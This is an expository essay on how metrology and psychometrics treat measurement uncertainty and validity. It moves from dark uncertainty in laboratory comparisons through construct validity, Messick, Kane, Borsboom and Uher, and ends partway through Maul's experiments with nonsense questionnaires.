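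Statisticians describe such results with a random-effects model:

x_i = μ + λ_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the result from laboratory i, and μ is the value common to all laboratories. The term ε_i is the error that the laboratory's stated uncertainty covers, and λ_i is a further deviation specific to that laboratory that nobody has accounted for. The model treats the λ_i as random draws from a distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation of that distribution, usually written τ, is the dark uncertainty.

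Suppose three laboratories measure the lead in water from the same bottle. They report 10.0, 10.5 and 11.0 micrograms per litre, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. If the stated uncertainties covered everything, the results would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, but it is 0.5. Since independent variances add up, we can estimate the dark uncertainty by subtracting:

τ = √(0.5² − 0.1²) = 0.49

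The average is 10.5 whether or not the analyst includes the dark uncertainty. Ignoring it gives the average a standard uncertainty of 0.1/√3, or 0.06. Including it gives 0.5/√3, or 0.29, which is five times as large. The estimate of τ is itself rough, because it comes from only three results. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.2 to 3.

An ambiguous measurand could explain the scatter. One laboratory may have filtered the water and measured only dissolved lead, while another may have used acid to dissolve the particles and measured those too. A third may have used a coarser filter. All three would have measured "the lead in the water", and all three results could be right. But unrecognised bias could produce the same three numbers, for instance if two of the laboratories used calibration solutions that had deteriorated. The model estimates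 how large the λ_i are but does not identify their cause.

The cause of the disagreement affects what the average means. If the laboratories have independent biases, their errors tend to cancel, so adding laboratories brings the average closer to the true value. If they measured different fractions of the lead, 10.5 may not be the amount of any fraction that a water company cares about. Adding laboratories would then only give a more precise average across the fractions that laboratories happen to measure.

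Dixson and colleagues at NIST found the same problem in computer chip manufacturing. Engineers need to know the width of the tiny raised lines on a chip. A line with a rectangular cross-section has a single width, but real lines are closer to trapezoids, so their width depends on the height at which it is measured. If a line is 12 nanometres (nm) wide at the top and 14 nm at the bottom, methods that respond mainly to the top, the middle and the bottom could give 12, 13 and 14 nm and all be correct. Methods also differ in how much of the chip they cover. An electron microscope images a small area, whereas X-ray scattering averages over many lines.

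An industry roadmap calls for an uncertainty of ±0.17 nm, at 95% coverage, by 2028, and recommends combining results from different methods to achieve it. Dixson and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of three methods on lines about 13 nm wide:

| Method | Width, with 95% uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscopy | 12.9 ± 0.3 nm |
| Scanning electron microscopy | 13.4 ± 0.2 nm |
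| X-ray scattering | 12.6 ± 0.3 nm |

If we assume these results are consistent and average them with weights based on their stated uncertainties, the uncertainty is about ±0.15 nm, which would seem to meet the roadmap's target. With a random-effects model, Dixson and colleagues obtained 13.0 ± 0.8 nm and a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm. Someone who had used only transmission microscopy and X-ray scattering might not have noticed a problem, since those two results roughly agree.

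The ambiguity about height cannot be the whole explanation, because the comparison already specified the width at the middle of the line. Some ambiguity may remain in how each method averages over lines of varying shape. But each method also relies on its own physical model to turn a signal into a width, and an error in that model would bias all of its results. A slight tilt of the electron beam could also bias them. Two microscopes with different tilts will give different widths for the same line, which reveals a problem, but two with the same tilt will give the same wrong width. Dark uncertainty estimated from a comparison is a lower limit, because a bias common to all the results adds nothing to their scatter.

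Better methods have made dark uncertainty easier to see. In some earlier comparisons, the stated uncertainties were large enough to hide any excess scatter, but disagreements between methods became visible as those uncertainties shrank. Dixson and colleagues recommend deliberately varying properties suspected of influencing the measurement. For example, if the correction for tilt is right, tilting the beam should not change the calculated width. Such a test can reveal a bias, but it cannot show which width the engineer wants.

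## What is construct validity, and what counts as evidence for it?

An engineer measuring the width of a line on a chip can remove much of the ambiguity by specifying the height at which to measure it. Proneness to anxiety is harder to define, and psychologists have no accepted measure of it to check a new test against. Defining it as whatever the test measures would not help, because psychologists want to explain and predict what people do outside the test.

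A committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) faced this problem between 1950 and 1954, when it tried to specify what research a publisher should do before releasing a test. It added a new category, construct validity, which a subcommittee that included Paul Meehl had formulated. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

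The older categories worked well where people agreed on a standard. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks wants only to know whether the scores predict job performance, which serves as the criterion. A spelling test can sample its words from the list pupils had to learn. Construct validation is for attributes that have neither an adequate criterion nor an agreed body of content to sample.

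Even when a criterion is available, it may measure the attribute no better than the test does. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who suspects that people who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and who checks this against psychiatrists' ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but his psychiatrist has rated him rigid because, although he seemed easy-going, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sign of rigidity than counting dots.

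### A network of laws

Many imperfect observations may together validate a measure when no single criterion can. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the connected laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A law may relate two constructs, two observable things, or one of each. At least some of the laws must involve observations, since otherwise no data could count against the theory.

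Their main example uses invented figures for a test, X, that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. The researcher starts from a theory about anxious people: their palms sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam, they think less efficiently after painful electric shocks, and the people they live with find them tense. If X measures anxiety proneness, it should correlate with all three. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Suppose X correlates 0.50 with sweating, 0.55 with inefficiency, 0.45 with ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Suppose also that patients diagnosed with an anxiety state score higher on average than depressed patients, who score higher than people with no diagnosis.

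The first correlation alone would not establish what X measures. A correlation of 0.50 means that X and sweating share a quarter of their variance (0.50 squared), which helps to predict sweating. But X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat on hearing that they had failed. If so, X should also be related to social class and career aims. If those correlations are negligible, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

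A failed prediction is harder to interpret because the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl let the researcher choose which to revise, but they require fresh data to support the revision. In the meantime, they want people who use the test in practice to treat the result as a reason to stop using it.

A high correlation can also count against a test's validity. Older children do better on intelligence tests, but a question that correlated 0.95 with age across a primary school would be suspect, because some younger children should outperform some older ones.

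Cronbach and Meehl also thought that a test could become better than the evidence that first supported it. People originally judged warmth by touch, and they took an interest in a column of mercury because it roughly matched what they felt. But observers agreed closely on the mercury's reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and now nobody would check a thermometer by hand. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was similarly accepted because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's schoolwork. The parallel seems incomplete, though, because the intelligence test had no counterpart to the kinetic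 theory.

Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, and we can sometimes put limits on it. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity, which leaves at most 84% due to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires an inventive solution, creativity may account for at least 0.60², or 36%. Cronbach and Meehl call this lower limit tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

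The method requires people to agree on the network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness can persuade the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychologists' laws were crude and only half explicit, which left the meaning of their constructs imprecise. They wrote that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is" because nobody had yet found all the laws involving it.

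### Separating the trait from the method

Two measurements can agree because they share the same error. Two electron microscopes with the same tilt will give the same wrong width, and people who tend to tick "agree" whatever the statement may get high scores on two different questionnaires. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

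Suppose that two schools assess reading comprehension and arithmetic, each with a written test and with a rating by the teacher. Every pupil has four scores, which can be paired in six ways:

| Pair of scores | Correlation in School A | Correlation in School B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test and reading rating | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic test and arithmetic rating | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Reading test and arithmetic test | 0.30 | 0.60 |
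| Reading rating and arithmetic rating | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reading test and arithmetic rating | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic test and reading rating | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The pattern in School A supports validity. Scores from two very different methods largely agree about who reads well (0.60), which is convergent evidence. Reading and arithmetic scores from the same method agree much less (0.30), which is discriminant evidence that the scores distinguish the two traits.

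In School B, pupils' reading test scores predict their arithmetic test scores better than they predict the teacher's ratings of their reading. This is probably a method effect. If the reason were that good readers are also good at arithmetic, reading test scores should also correlate with arithmetic ratings, but that correlation is only 0.15. Some pupils may be good at written tests of any kind, and a teacher's general impression of a pupil may influence both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high.

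Campbell and Fiske gauge the method's contribution by comparing correlations between different traits within a method and across methods. The difference is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 in School A and 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 in School B. If each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, and the two methods are independent, the trait's share of the variance equals the correlation between two measures of the same trait:

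School A: 0.60 (trait) + 0.10 (method) = 0.70

School B: 0.25 (trait) + 0.45 (method) = 0.70

Repeating the same test would reproduce both the trait and the method effect, so reliability is 0.70 in both schools. Reliability alone is therefore no reason to prefer School A's scores.

Campbell and Fiske found that real data often looked more like School B's. In a 1934 study, pupils rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word-association test was unreliable, which lowers any correlation with it, but the standard correction for unreliability raises these correlations only to between 0.18 and 0.28.

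Correlations between measures can be misleading when all the measures use the same method. In interviews by Burwen and Campbell (1957), people's attitudes to their fathers correlated 0.64 with their attitudes to bosses and 0.65 with their attitudes to peers. The second correlation counts against explaining the first by a general attitude to authority, because peers have no authority. When attitudes to bosses were measured by both the interview and a checklist of traits, the two measures correlated −0.10.

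If the results of two methods disagree, one or both methods may be bad, or there may be no single trait for them to measure. Discriminant evidence is also never complete, since a test of social poise may be distinguishable from a test of interest in art but not from a test of leadership. Whether something counts as a trait or a method effect depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with statements is a nuisance in an anxiety questionnaire, but it is what a researcher studying acquiescence wants to measure.

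Psychologists still use the approach, but they haven't settled how to analyse the tables. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh and colleagues (2026) note that the statistical models meant to replace Campbell and Fiske's comparisons often fail to produce a stable solution, and that experts disagree about which model to use.

### From a score to a decision

Test makers could choose from a growing list of kinds of validity, and some treated one kind as a substitute for another. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, opposed this. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats content, criteria and correlations as evidence for a single judgement about whether theory and evidence support the interpretations and actions that people base on the scores.

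Messick divides what can go wrong into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means a test is too narrow, as when a test of reading comprehension contains only short news reports. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct also affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science test in difficult prose penalises poor readers, or too easy, as when a pupil has already read the passage in a reading test. Neither problem is random error, and Messick thinks both are present in every assessment.

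What counts as irrelevant depends on how people define the construct. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas may contaminate scores on a test of mathematical knowledge. But the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes that skill. A test of mathematical power that ignored the skill would underrepresent the construct.

Messick's most disputed step was to include the consequences of testing in validity, mainly as a sign that something may be wrong with the scores. Suppose an employment test leads a firm to hire fewer people from one group. If the test demands sophisticated reading that the job doesn't require, the hiring gap points to construct-irrelevant variance and counts against the test's validity. If the test measures only skills the job needs, and the groups differ in those skills, the gap is a matter for social policy,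 not validity. Messick also thought that a label such as "intelligence" or "competence" implies a value judgement that influences how people use a score, so anyone who defends the label should defend the judgement too.

Nobody can collect every kind of evidence about every test. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed a way of deciding what to look for. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, and in related work, starts from the proposed use and sets out the argument that leads from a person's answers to a decision. One of his examples is a test that places students in either calculus or remedial algebra. Suppose that a student answers 24 of 40 algebra questions correctly and the college places her in the remedial course. The argument might run as follows:

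1. Her answers earn a score of 60%.
2. She would get about 60% on other questions of the same kind.
3. Her score reflects her algebra, and not her reading or her speed.
4. Students need better algebra than hers to succeed in calculus.
5. She will do better if she takes the remedial course first.

Any step can fail even if the others hold. If the calculus course uses little algebra, her score may accurately measure her algebra skills and still be a bad reason to keep her out. Kane judges the whole argument by whether it is complete and coherent and whether its assumptions are plausible.

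An argument like this can be missing a step without anyone noticing. Messick pointed out that Kane's original version, which had seven assumptions, did not examine the use of a total score. A total lets a student make up for weakness in fractions with strength in equations, but calculus may require both. Messick would use a general list of kinds of evidence to check for such omissions.

Three American professional bodies adopted much of this thinking in AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). They apply the word "valid" to interpretations of scores for particular uses and advise against speaking of "the validity of the test". They also distinguish five sources of evidence, which one could apply to the placement test like this:

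| Source of evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the questions cover the algebra that the calculus course requires |
| Response processes | Whether students do the algebra or work backwards from the multiple-choice answers |
| Internal structure | Whether the questions reflect one skill or several |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go with other algebra scores, are less related to reading scores, and predict calculus grades |
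| Consequences of testing | Whether low scorers benefit from taking the remedial course first |

A test doesn't need all five kinds of evidence, but each claim in the argument needs support. Evidence on internal structure is probably the easiest to collect, because it requires only the test itself, but the statistics can look good even for a questionnaire whose items are meaningless. Evidence on response processes also covers how graders assign marks. If teachers mark essays for their content, somebody should check that neat handwriting doesn't raise the marks. Similarly, someone evaluating an AI system might check whether the judge favours long answers.

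Evidence from the fifth source can overturn a decision that the other sources support. AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The test may accurately predict who will do well there. But the children with low scores may be the ones who would gain most from attending, in which case the test's accuracy wouldn't justify turning them away. In June 2024, the three organizations appointed a committee to revise the *Standards* (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*).

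### Does the attribute have to exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much shorter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Temperature exists, and a change in temperature makes the alcohol in a thermometer rise or fall. By this definition, the thermometer is valid for measuring temperature whether or not anyone has collected evidence about it.

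In *The End of Construct Validity*, Borsboom and co-authors' (2009) main objection to Messick's approach is that good evidence can support a false interpretation. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and for a time their evidence seemed good. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, measurements of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory, even though phlogiston never existed. Borsboom and co-authors regard this as absurd. They add that the best-supported interpretation of a bad test may be that it measures nothing, and that interpretation would then have high construct validity.

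Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh argued in *Validity and Truth* (2003) that a test is valid for an attribute only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. Calling this interpretation of the scores "valid" then adds nothing to calling it true, and they would rather use the word for a feature of the test.

The causal condition also excludes some measures that correlations alone might support. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because they are older. Shoe size would therefore correlate with reading scores, vocabulary and years of schooling, much as a reading test should. But learning to read doesn't make anyone's feet grow, so shoe size is not a measure of reading. A good nomological network would also rule out shoe size, since the correlation should largely disappear among children of the same age, but this requires a theory detailed enough to make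 that prediction.

Borsboom and his colleagues think that psychologists have no such theories. Physicists could locate temperature in a network of exact laws, but self-esteem and extraversion have only a collection of modest correlations, which is not a network in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. Cronbach and Meehl called their own networks vague and incomplete but expected research to fill them in. Borsboom (2006) found that psychologists were still mostly computing internal consistency and inspecting tables of correlations, as they had in the 1950s. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, defends the 1955 programme but agrees that few researchers have carried it out, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

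Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that researchers should spend less time studying how an attribute relates to other attributes and more time studying how it produces the scores. For a reading test, that means finding out what pupils do between seeing a question and choosing an answer, and how better readers do it differently. This overlaps with evidence about response processes, one of the five sources of validity evidence in the *Standards*.

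### Why many theorists still validate interpretations and uses

Whether the phlogiston objection succeeds depends on what "valid" means. A defender of Messick can say that it means something like "reasonable given the evidence", and a reasonable belief can turn out to be false. A school choosing a test has only evidence to go on. Borsboom would also need evidence to show that reading ability exists and causes the scores, and much of it would probably be of the kinds that Messick lists. Still, it seems better to call the phlogiston measurements well supported but invalid, because otherwise we have no word for what the chemists got wrong.

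The causal definition doesn't account for degrees of validity. In the invented example, reading ability presumably causes 60% of the variation in School A's reading scores and 25% in School B's. Taken literally, the definition makes both tests valid for measuring reading. It would also make School B's reading test valid for measuring skill at written tests, which causes more of the variation in its scores than reading ability does. Borsboom could reply that a method effect is a separate fault. But someone choosing between the two tests needs to know how large that fault is, and Campbell and Fiske's comparison helps estimate it.

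Some attributes fit the causal picture badly. Socio-economic status, for example, consists of income, job prestige and education rather than causing them. On the causal account, we could not validly measure status from these three unless we found an underlying attribute that causes them. One could accept this and call the result an index, which summarises several facts, instead of a measurement.

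Cronbach and Meehl gave another reason for attaching validity to interpretations. They wrote that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences", because a single test can support both good and bad inferences. A mathematics test may accurately show what a pupil has learned but be a poor guide to how good the teacher is. Under the causal account, one can partly handle this by asking about each attribute separately, but the account does not cover decisions such as whom to admit.

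Shepard (2016) defends including use in the definition of validity because people always design tests for some purpose, so researchers should evaluate them for that purpose. But she thinks Messick was wrong to put interpretation and use, and evidence and consequences, in a four-cell table, because it encouraged people to separate things that belong together.

Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people take it to mean and whether they should use it for a given purpose. He wants to separate them because each requires its own methods. The kindergarten case supports him. Data on how well children do can show that the readiness test predicts performance, but to justify admitting children by score, the district also has to compare what low scorers gain from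 attending with what they gain from waiting, and decide whom kindergarten is for. If the district calls the whole arrangement "invalid", people can't tell whether it should replace the test or the admissions policy.

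## How far can one framework be translated into the other?

Metrologists and psychometricians both ask whether a number means what people take it to mean, but they use different words. *Measurement Across the Sciences* is the fullest attempt to match the two vocabularies. Mari, a metrologist, wrote it with Wilson and Maul, who are psychometricians. They say that none of them knew the other field existed until their own interests led them to it. They treat precision and similar features as properties of measuring instruments in general, so a reading test has them just as a spring balance does.

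### Matching the terms

The table lists their main pairs, with the point at which each match starts to fail.

| Metrology | Nearest idea in psychometrics | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: how closely repeated readings agree | Reliability | Reliability also depends on how much the people tested differ from one another |
| Trueness: how close the average of many readings comes to a reference value | Early definitions of validity | Psychometricians rarely have a reference value |
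| Accuracy: how close a single reading comes to a reference value | Validity in its oldest sense | The *Standards* now apply validity to interpretations and uses |
| Influence property | Source of construct-irrelevant variance | A disturbance that affects everybody equally adds no variance |
| System of quantities connected by laws | Nomological network | Psychologists have few exact laws |
| Intended and effective property coincide | Ideal validity | Nothing on the metrological side covers the consequences of using a score |

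Precision and reliability are the closest pair, but precision is a spread in the units of the measurement, while reliability is a proportion between 0 and 1. If a reading test has an error variance of 20 and a true-score variance of 80, its reliability is 80/100, or 0.8, and one pupil's repeated scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. In a selective school where everyone reads well, the true-score variance might be only 20, which would lower the reliability to 20/40, or 0.5, even though the test is just as precise. Psychometricians also report the 4.5 points directly, as the standard error of measurement, which is a better translation of precision than reliability is.

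The match between influence properties and construct-irrelevant variance is less exact. If half a class takes a test next to a building site and each student there loses five points, the noise is both an influence property and a source of irrelevant variance. If the whole class sits there, every score drops by five points but the variance doesn't change. A metrologist would still call the results biased, though nobody could detect the bias from that class's scores alone.

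Noise causes a further difficulty. Mari and colleagues use it to show how an effective property can differ from an intended one. The test's makers want to know how well a student understands a text in good conditions, and in a noisy room the student understands less, much as the steel rod expanded in a warm room. But noise may instead leave the student's understanding intact and only cause slips in marking the answers, in which case it disturbs the instrument. An engineer can separate the two effects by warming the rod and not the caliper, but nobody can expose the test to noise without also exposing the student.

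Some of metrology's terms translate in principle but are hard to apply. The selectivity of a spring balance with respect to temperature is the change in temperature divided by the change it causes in the balance's reading while the weight stays the same, so a high value is good. A mathematics test has a selectivity with respect to reading ability in the same sense, but calculating it would require pupils known to be equal in mathematics and different in reading. The maker of a balance has a laboratory and known weights, and Mari and colleagues concede that most psychological tests have no equivalent. They suggest rougher checks. For example, if a panel of judges agrees that one pupil reads better than another, a reading test should tell the two apart.

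Their account of validity distinguishes intended from effective properties, and treats validity as ideal when the two coincide perfectly. They regard this account as most compatible with Borsboom's causal definition, but it works better for School B's reading test. Taken literally, the causal definition made that test valid for both reading ability and skill at written tests. If validity requires the intended and effective properties to coincide, the test is not fully valid for either, because a mixture of the two skills affects its scores.

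A careless definition of the intended property can make this kind of validity too easy to achieve. If a test's makers say they intend to measure whatever the test responds to, the intended and effective properties coincide by definition, as they did under the operational definition of the metal sheet's thickness. The account therefore needs an intended property specified independently of the test.

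The translation also leaves out much of what Messick and Kane meant by validity. Metrologists set a target uncertainty to decide whether a result is good enough for a purpose, but they have no term for whether the purpose is a good one. Mari and colleagues accept that tests have uses other than measurement, such as making students study. They observe that the *Standards* never define "measurement" and seem to use it interchangeably with "testing" and "assessment". In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues would define validity causally and restrict it to measurement. This would make the translation easier because some other concept would cover the other uses of tests.

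### Who reads, and what counts as reading

Definitional uncertainty has no row in the table because neither reliability nor a standard error includes it. Mari and colleagues argue that the human sciences still regularly face it, and they find it in three places in reading comprehension.

It may be unclear who or what has the ability. Most tests have been built on the assumption that it belongs to one person working alone. In some current theories, it belongs to a group, or to a person together with the resources around them. A test's makers have to choose between these views when they decide whether students may use the Internet while they read.

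It may also be unclear what reading comprehension includes. Reading speed and critical analysis of a text's claims could each be part of it. Fluent recognition of written words and awareness of the meaningful parts of words (such as "un-" and "-able") might be parts of comprehension or causes of it.

Finally, people may disagree about what the ability consists of in a particular person. For example, they may differ on whether a blind student has shown that she can read if she listens to a passage through a text-to-speech program and answers every question correctly.

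Suppose that she scores 580 with the program and 430 on equally difficult passages in braille, which she learned late, and that each score has a standard error of 20 points. Doubling the length of the test would reduce that error to about 14 points but wouldn't change the 150-point gap. Both scores fit the phrase "reading comprehension". A university that wants to know whether she can follow its courses should probably use the 580, while a teacher planning her braille lessons needs the 430. A student who reads only print would not have this gap, so the definitional uncertainty of a single test can differ from person to person.

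Better testing can reduce other uncertainties. If students get passages of different difficulty and nobody allows for this, Mari and colleagues would call the result calibration uncertainty. Examiners who word the same question differently add instrumental uncertainty. The test can also change the student, much as a cold thermometer cools a small body. Students who get the hardest questions first may lose confidence and do worse on the easy ones.

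Someone has to decide whether a skill is part of a construct or only a cause of it before a psychometrician can say that a test underrepresents the construct. If fluent word recognition is part of reading comprehension, for example, a comprehension test that leaves it out has construct underrepresentation. If it is only a cause of comprehension, the test should leave it out.

But settling a psychological definition may not be entirely a matter of choice. No research could discover which thickness "the thickness of the sheet" refers to, whereas Cronbach and Meehl expected research to show more precisely what anxiety is. If studies found that training in word recognition improves comprehension only up to a certain speed, that would be a reason to treat word recognition as a cause of comprehension. A psychological definition may lack detail partly because researchers don't yet know enough, and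 more data could help.

### Two moves away from "true"

A historical parallel also seems to bring the fields closer. Fisher and Stenner (2017), in *Towards an alignment of engineering and psychometric approaches to uncertainty in measurement*, compare metrology's move from the Error Approach to the Uncertainty Approach with a change in psychometrics. Psychometricians have relied less on the classical theory of true scores and more on models of how a person responds to each question. The best known of these comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

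probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The probability is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty.

The change affects which scores look uncertain. Take a test of 20 equally difficult questions. A student with a 50% chance of answering each correctly would get 10 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2. For a student with a 95% chance on each, the standard deviation is only 1.0, so the stronger student's score seems more certain. Rasch's model reverses the order, because the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the standard deviation of the score, which gives 0.45 units for the first student and 1.0 for the stronger one. The stronger student will reliably get about 19 right,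 but so would many better readers, because the questions are too easy to tell them apart.

This resembles good practice in metrology, since the uncertainty now concerns the ability and not just the score. The parallel is weaker for definitional uncertainty, because Rasch's model gives each person one ability, and the standard error approaches zero as the number of questions grows. That fits the GUM's assumption of an essentially unique value better than the VIM3's view that no measurement can narrow the result to a single value. Fisher and Stenner also sketch an uncertainty budget for psychological tests and ask how to fill in the amounts, but its entries for sampling, the number of questions and poor fit to the model would not cover the blind student's 150 points.

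The two fields were also moving away from different concepts. Metrologists came to doubt that they could know a true value, or that there was always just one. Psychometricians were moving away from the true score, which includes any constant bias and so is not a true value in the metrologists' sense.

### The weight of an apple and its price

Jana Uher, a psychologist at the University of Greenwich, thinks this kind of translation hides a missing step. In *Statistics is not measurement* (Uher, 2025), she points out that a shopkeeper measures the weight of apples but not their price. Weight is a physical property of the apples, which act on the scales. Price is a number that people attach to the apples for a purpose, and it changes with supply and demand even if the apples stay the same. She thinks psychometric scores are more like prices than weights.

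She counts something as a measurement only if the result is connected both to the measurand, through a documented chain of interactions (as when a patient's body warms a thermometer), and to a known reference quantity, such as the kelvin. Statistical methods supply neither connection, because they find patterns in data regardless of what the data represent. For example, a correlation is calculated the same way for reading scores as for crop yields.

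Test scores usually have no unit and are interpreted by comparison with other people's scores. Suppose a ten-year-old scores 600 on a reading test with an average of 500. Ten years later, when the average child reads better, the test's makers reset the average to 500. A ten-year-old who gives the same answers now scores 560, despite reading just as well as the first child.

In an earlier article, *Quantitative psychology under scrutiny*, Uher (2021) objects that psychologists fit the way they generate data to the results they want. A questionnaire's makers may keep only the items that produce convenient statistics. Uher thinks they should start with how the attribute produces the answers. She also doubts that some constructs name a single thing that could affect test results. "Extraversion" covers sociable behaviour, feelings of energy and attitudes to other people, which never all occur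 at one moment. She argues that people combine these into one idea, then mistake the idea for something inside a person that causes the behaviour.

Researchers can make a similar mistake with rating scales. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" next to "I enjoy parties" has judged a sentence, and a researcher who treats the tick as a measurement of the person's sociability has confused the description with what it describes. Uher wants psychologists to use AI language models to help analyse answers that people give in their own words, and she warns against using such models to write more standardised items for rating scales.

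Uher therefore rejects proposals to widen the definition of measurement to admit psychology, including work by Mari. Metrologists deal with relations that hold everywhere, such as Ohm's law, whereas psychologists study people, who develop and change how they interpret their own experience. Borrowing terms from metrology would suggest that psychologists have built the same kind of connection to a measurand that physicists have. She does not deny that test scores can predict things or be useful.

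### How much of the gap can psychometricians close?

A physical measurement is traceable if a chain of calibrations connects it to a unit. Reading comprehension has no standard object to supply a reference quantity at the start of such a chain, but Mari and colleagues suggest that the answers of an original sample of readers could take its place. To calibrate a new set of questions, researchers give it to a second sample and compare the answers with those of the original sample. The chain stays short if they compare every new set with the same original sample.

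This would deal with the child whose 600 became 560, because the same answers would still earn 600 with the original sample as the reference. The arbitrary choice of sample is not a serious objection, since until 2019 the kilogram was the mass of one particular metal cylinder near Paris. But the chain leads only to how some other children answered some questions, so it supplies Uher's connection to a reference but not her connection to the measurand. The kilogram did not have this problem because a balance responds to mass in a way that physicists understand.

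Research on how readers arrive at their answers could supply part of what is missing. Mislevy's foreword to the book explains that questions tend to be harder when a passage has complicated syntax or words that the reader has rarely met. If researchers can predict from the text alone how difficult new questions will be, they have some evidence, before anybody takes the test, about what affects the results. The prediction is rough because a word's frequency across many texts only approximates how well a particular reader knows it. Cricketers, for example, know the word "googly", which most people don't.

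Mislevy would examine how closely an educational test approximates the book's conditions for measurement, and for which people and situations, rather than assume that it meets them. The approximation should be best when the people tested have had similar experiences, so that the same things make questions hard for all of them. For some individuals it may fail altogether, and he asks, "Does the putative property exist for such an individual?" He later wrote *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* with Uher and ten others, so supporters and opponents of translation are not two separate camps.

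It seems better to treat translation as a matter of degree than to accept or reject it as a whole. Uher's objection is strongest against a questionnaire on extraversion, where it is unclear what single property could produce the answers. It is weaker against a reading test whose makers can say what a good reader does differently and predict which questions will be hard. Even these makers can borrow the terms "influence property" and "definitional uncertainty" more safely than "accuracy", because accuracy requires a reference value and they don't have one for reading.

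Metrologists do not all agree on how to translate, either. For Mari and colleagues, the student is the object and the test is the instrument. Pendrill, in *Quality Assured Measurement*, treats the person responding as the instrument and the question's difficulty as the property that acts on it. Tiredness is then a fault in the instrument, whereas for Mari and colleagues it changes the object. Both schemes can describe the same answers, so a claim that "the instrument is biased" is unclear unless it specifies the scheme.

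The question of what counts as measurement has at least entered the standard literature. Borsboom found no discussion of it in an earlier edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, but Cook and Pitoniak's fifth edition ends with a 66-page chapter on the subject, *On the Nature of Measurement* by Briggs, Maul and McGrane (2025). *When Is Classroom Assessment Educational Measurement?* applies the question to individual teaching practices, classifying them by theory, instrumentation, scales and units, and modelling. By these criteria, a grade tied to a learning standard can count as measurement, but a teacher's detailed comments on the same work do not.

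## Where do the two frameworks give different verdicts?

Psychologists usually defend a questionnaire by showing statistically that people answer its items consistently, that the answers seem to reflect one or two underlying attributes, and that the total score correlates with other measures. In 2017, the psychometrician Andrew Maul applied these checks to questionnaires that were not about anything, and the questionnaires passed. A metrologist would have objected before anyone answered an item, because nobody had specified a measurand.

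### Questionnaires about nothing

Maul's first experiment, which Arias et al. describe in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (2020), had 400 participants. It used the psychologist Carol Dweck's questionnaire on whether people can change how intelligent they are, with the nonsense word "gavagai" in place of "intelligence". One item read, "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are." In the second experiment, the items were lines of the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. In the third, they had no text, only numbers.

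| Items | Common variance explained | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about being "gavagai" | 99%, by two correlated factors | 0.91 |
| Scrambled Latin | 92%, by one factor | 0.96 |
| Numbers only | 98%, by one factor | 0.96 |

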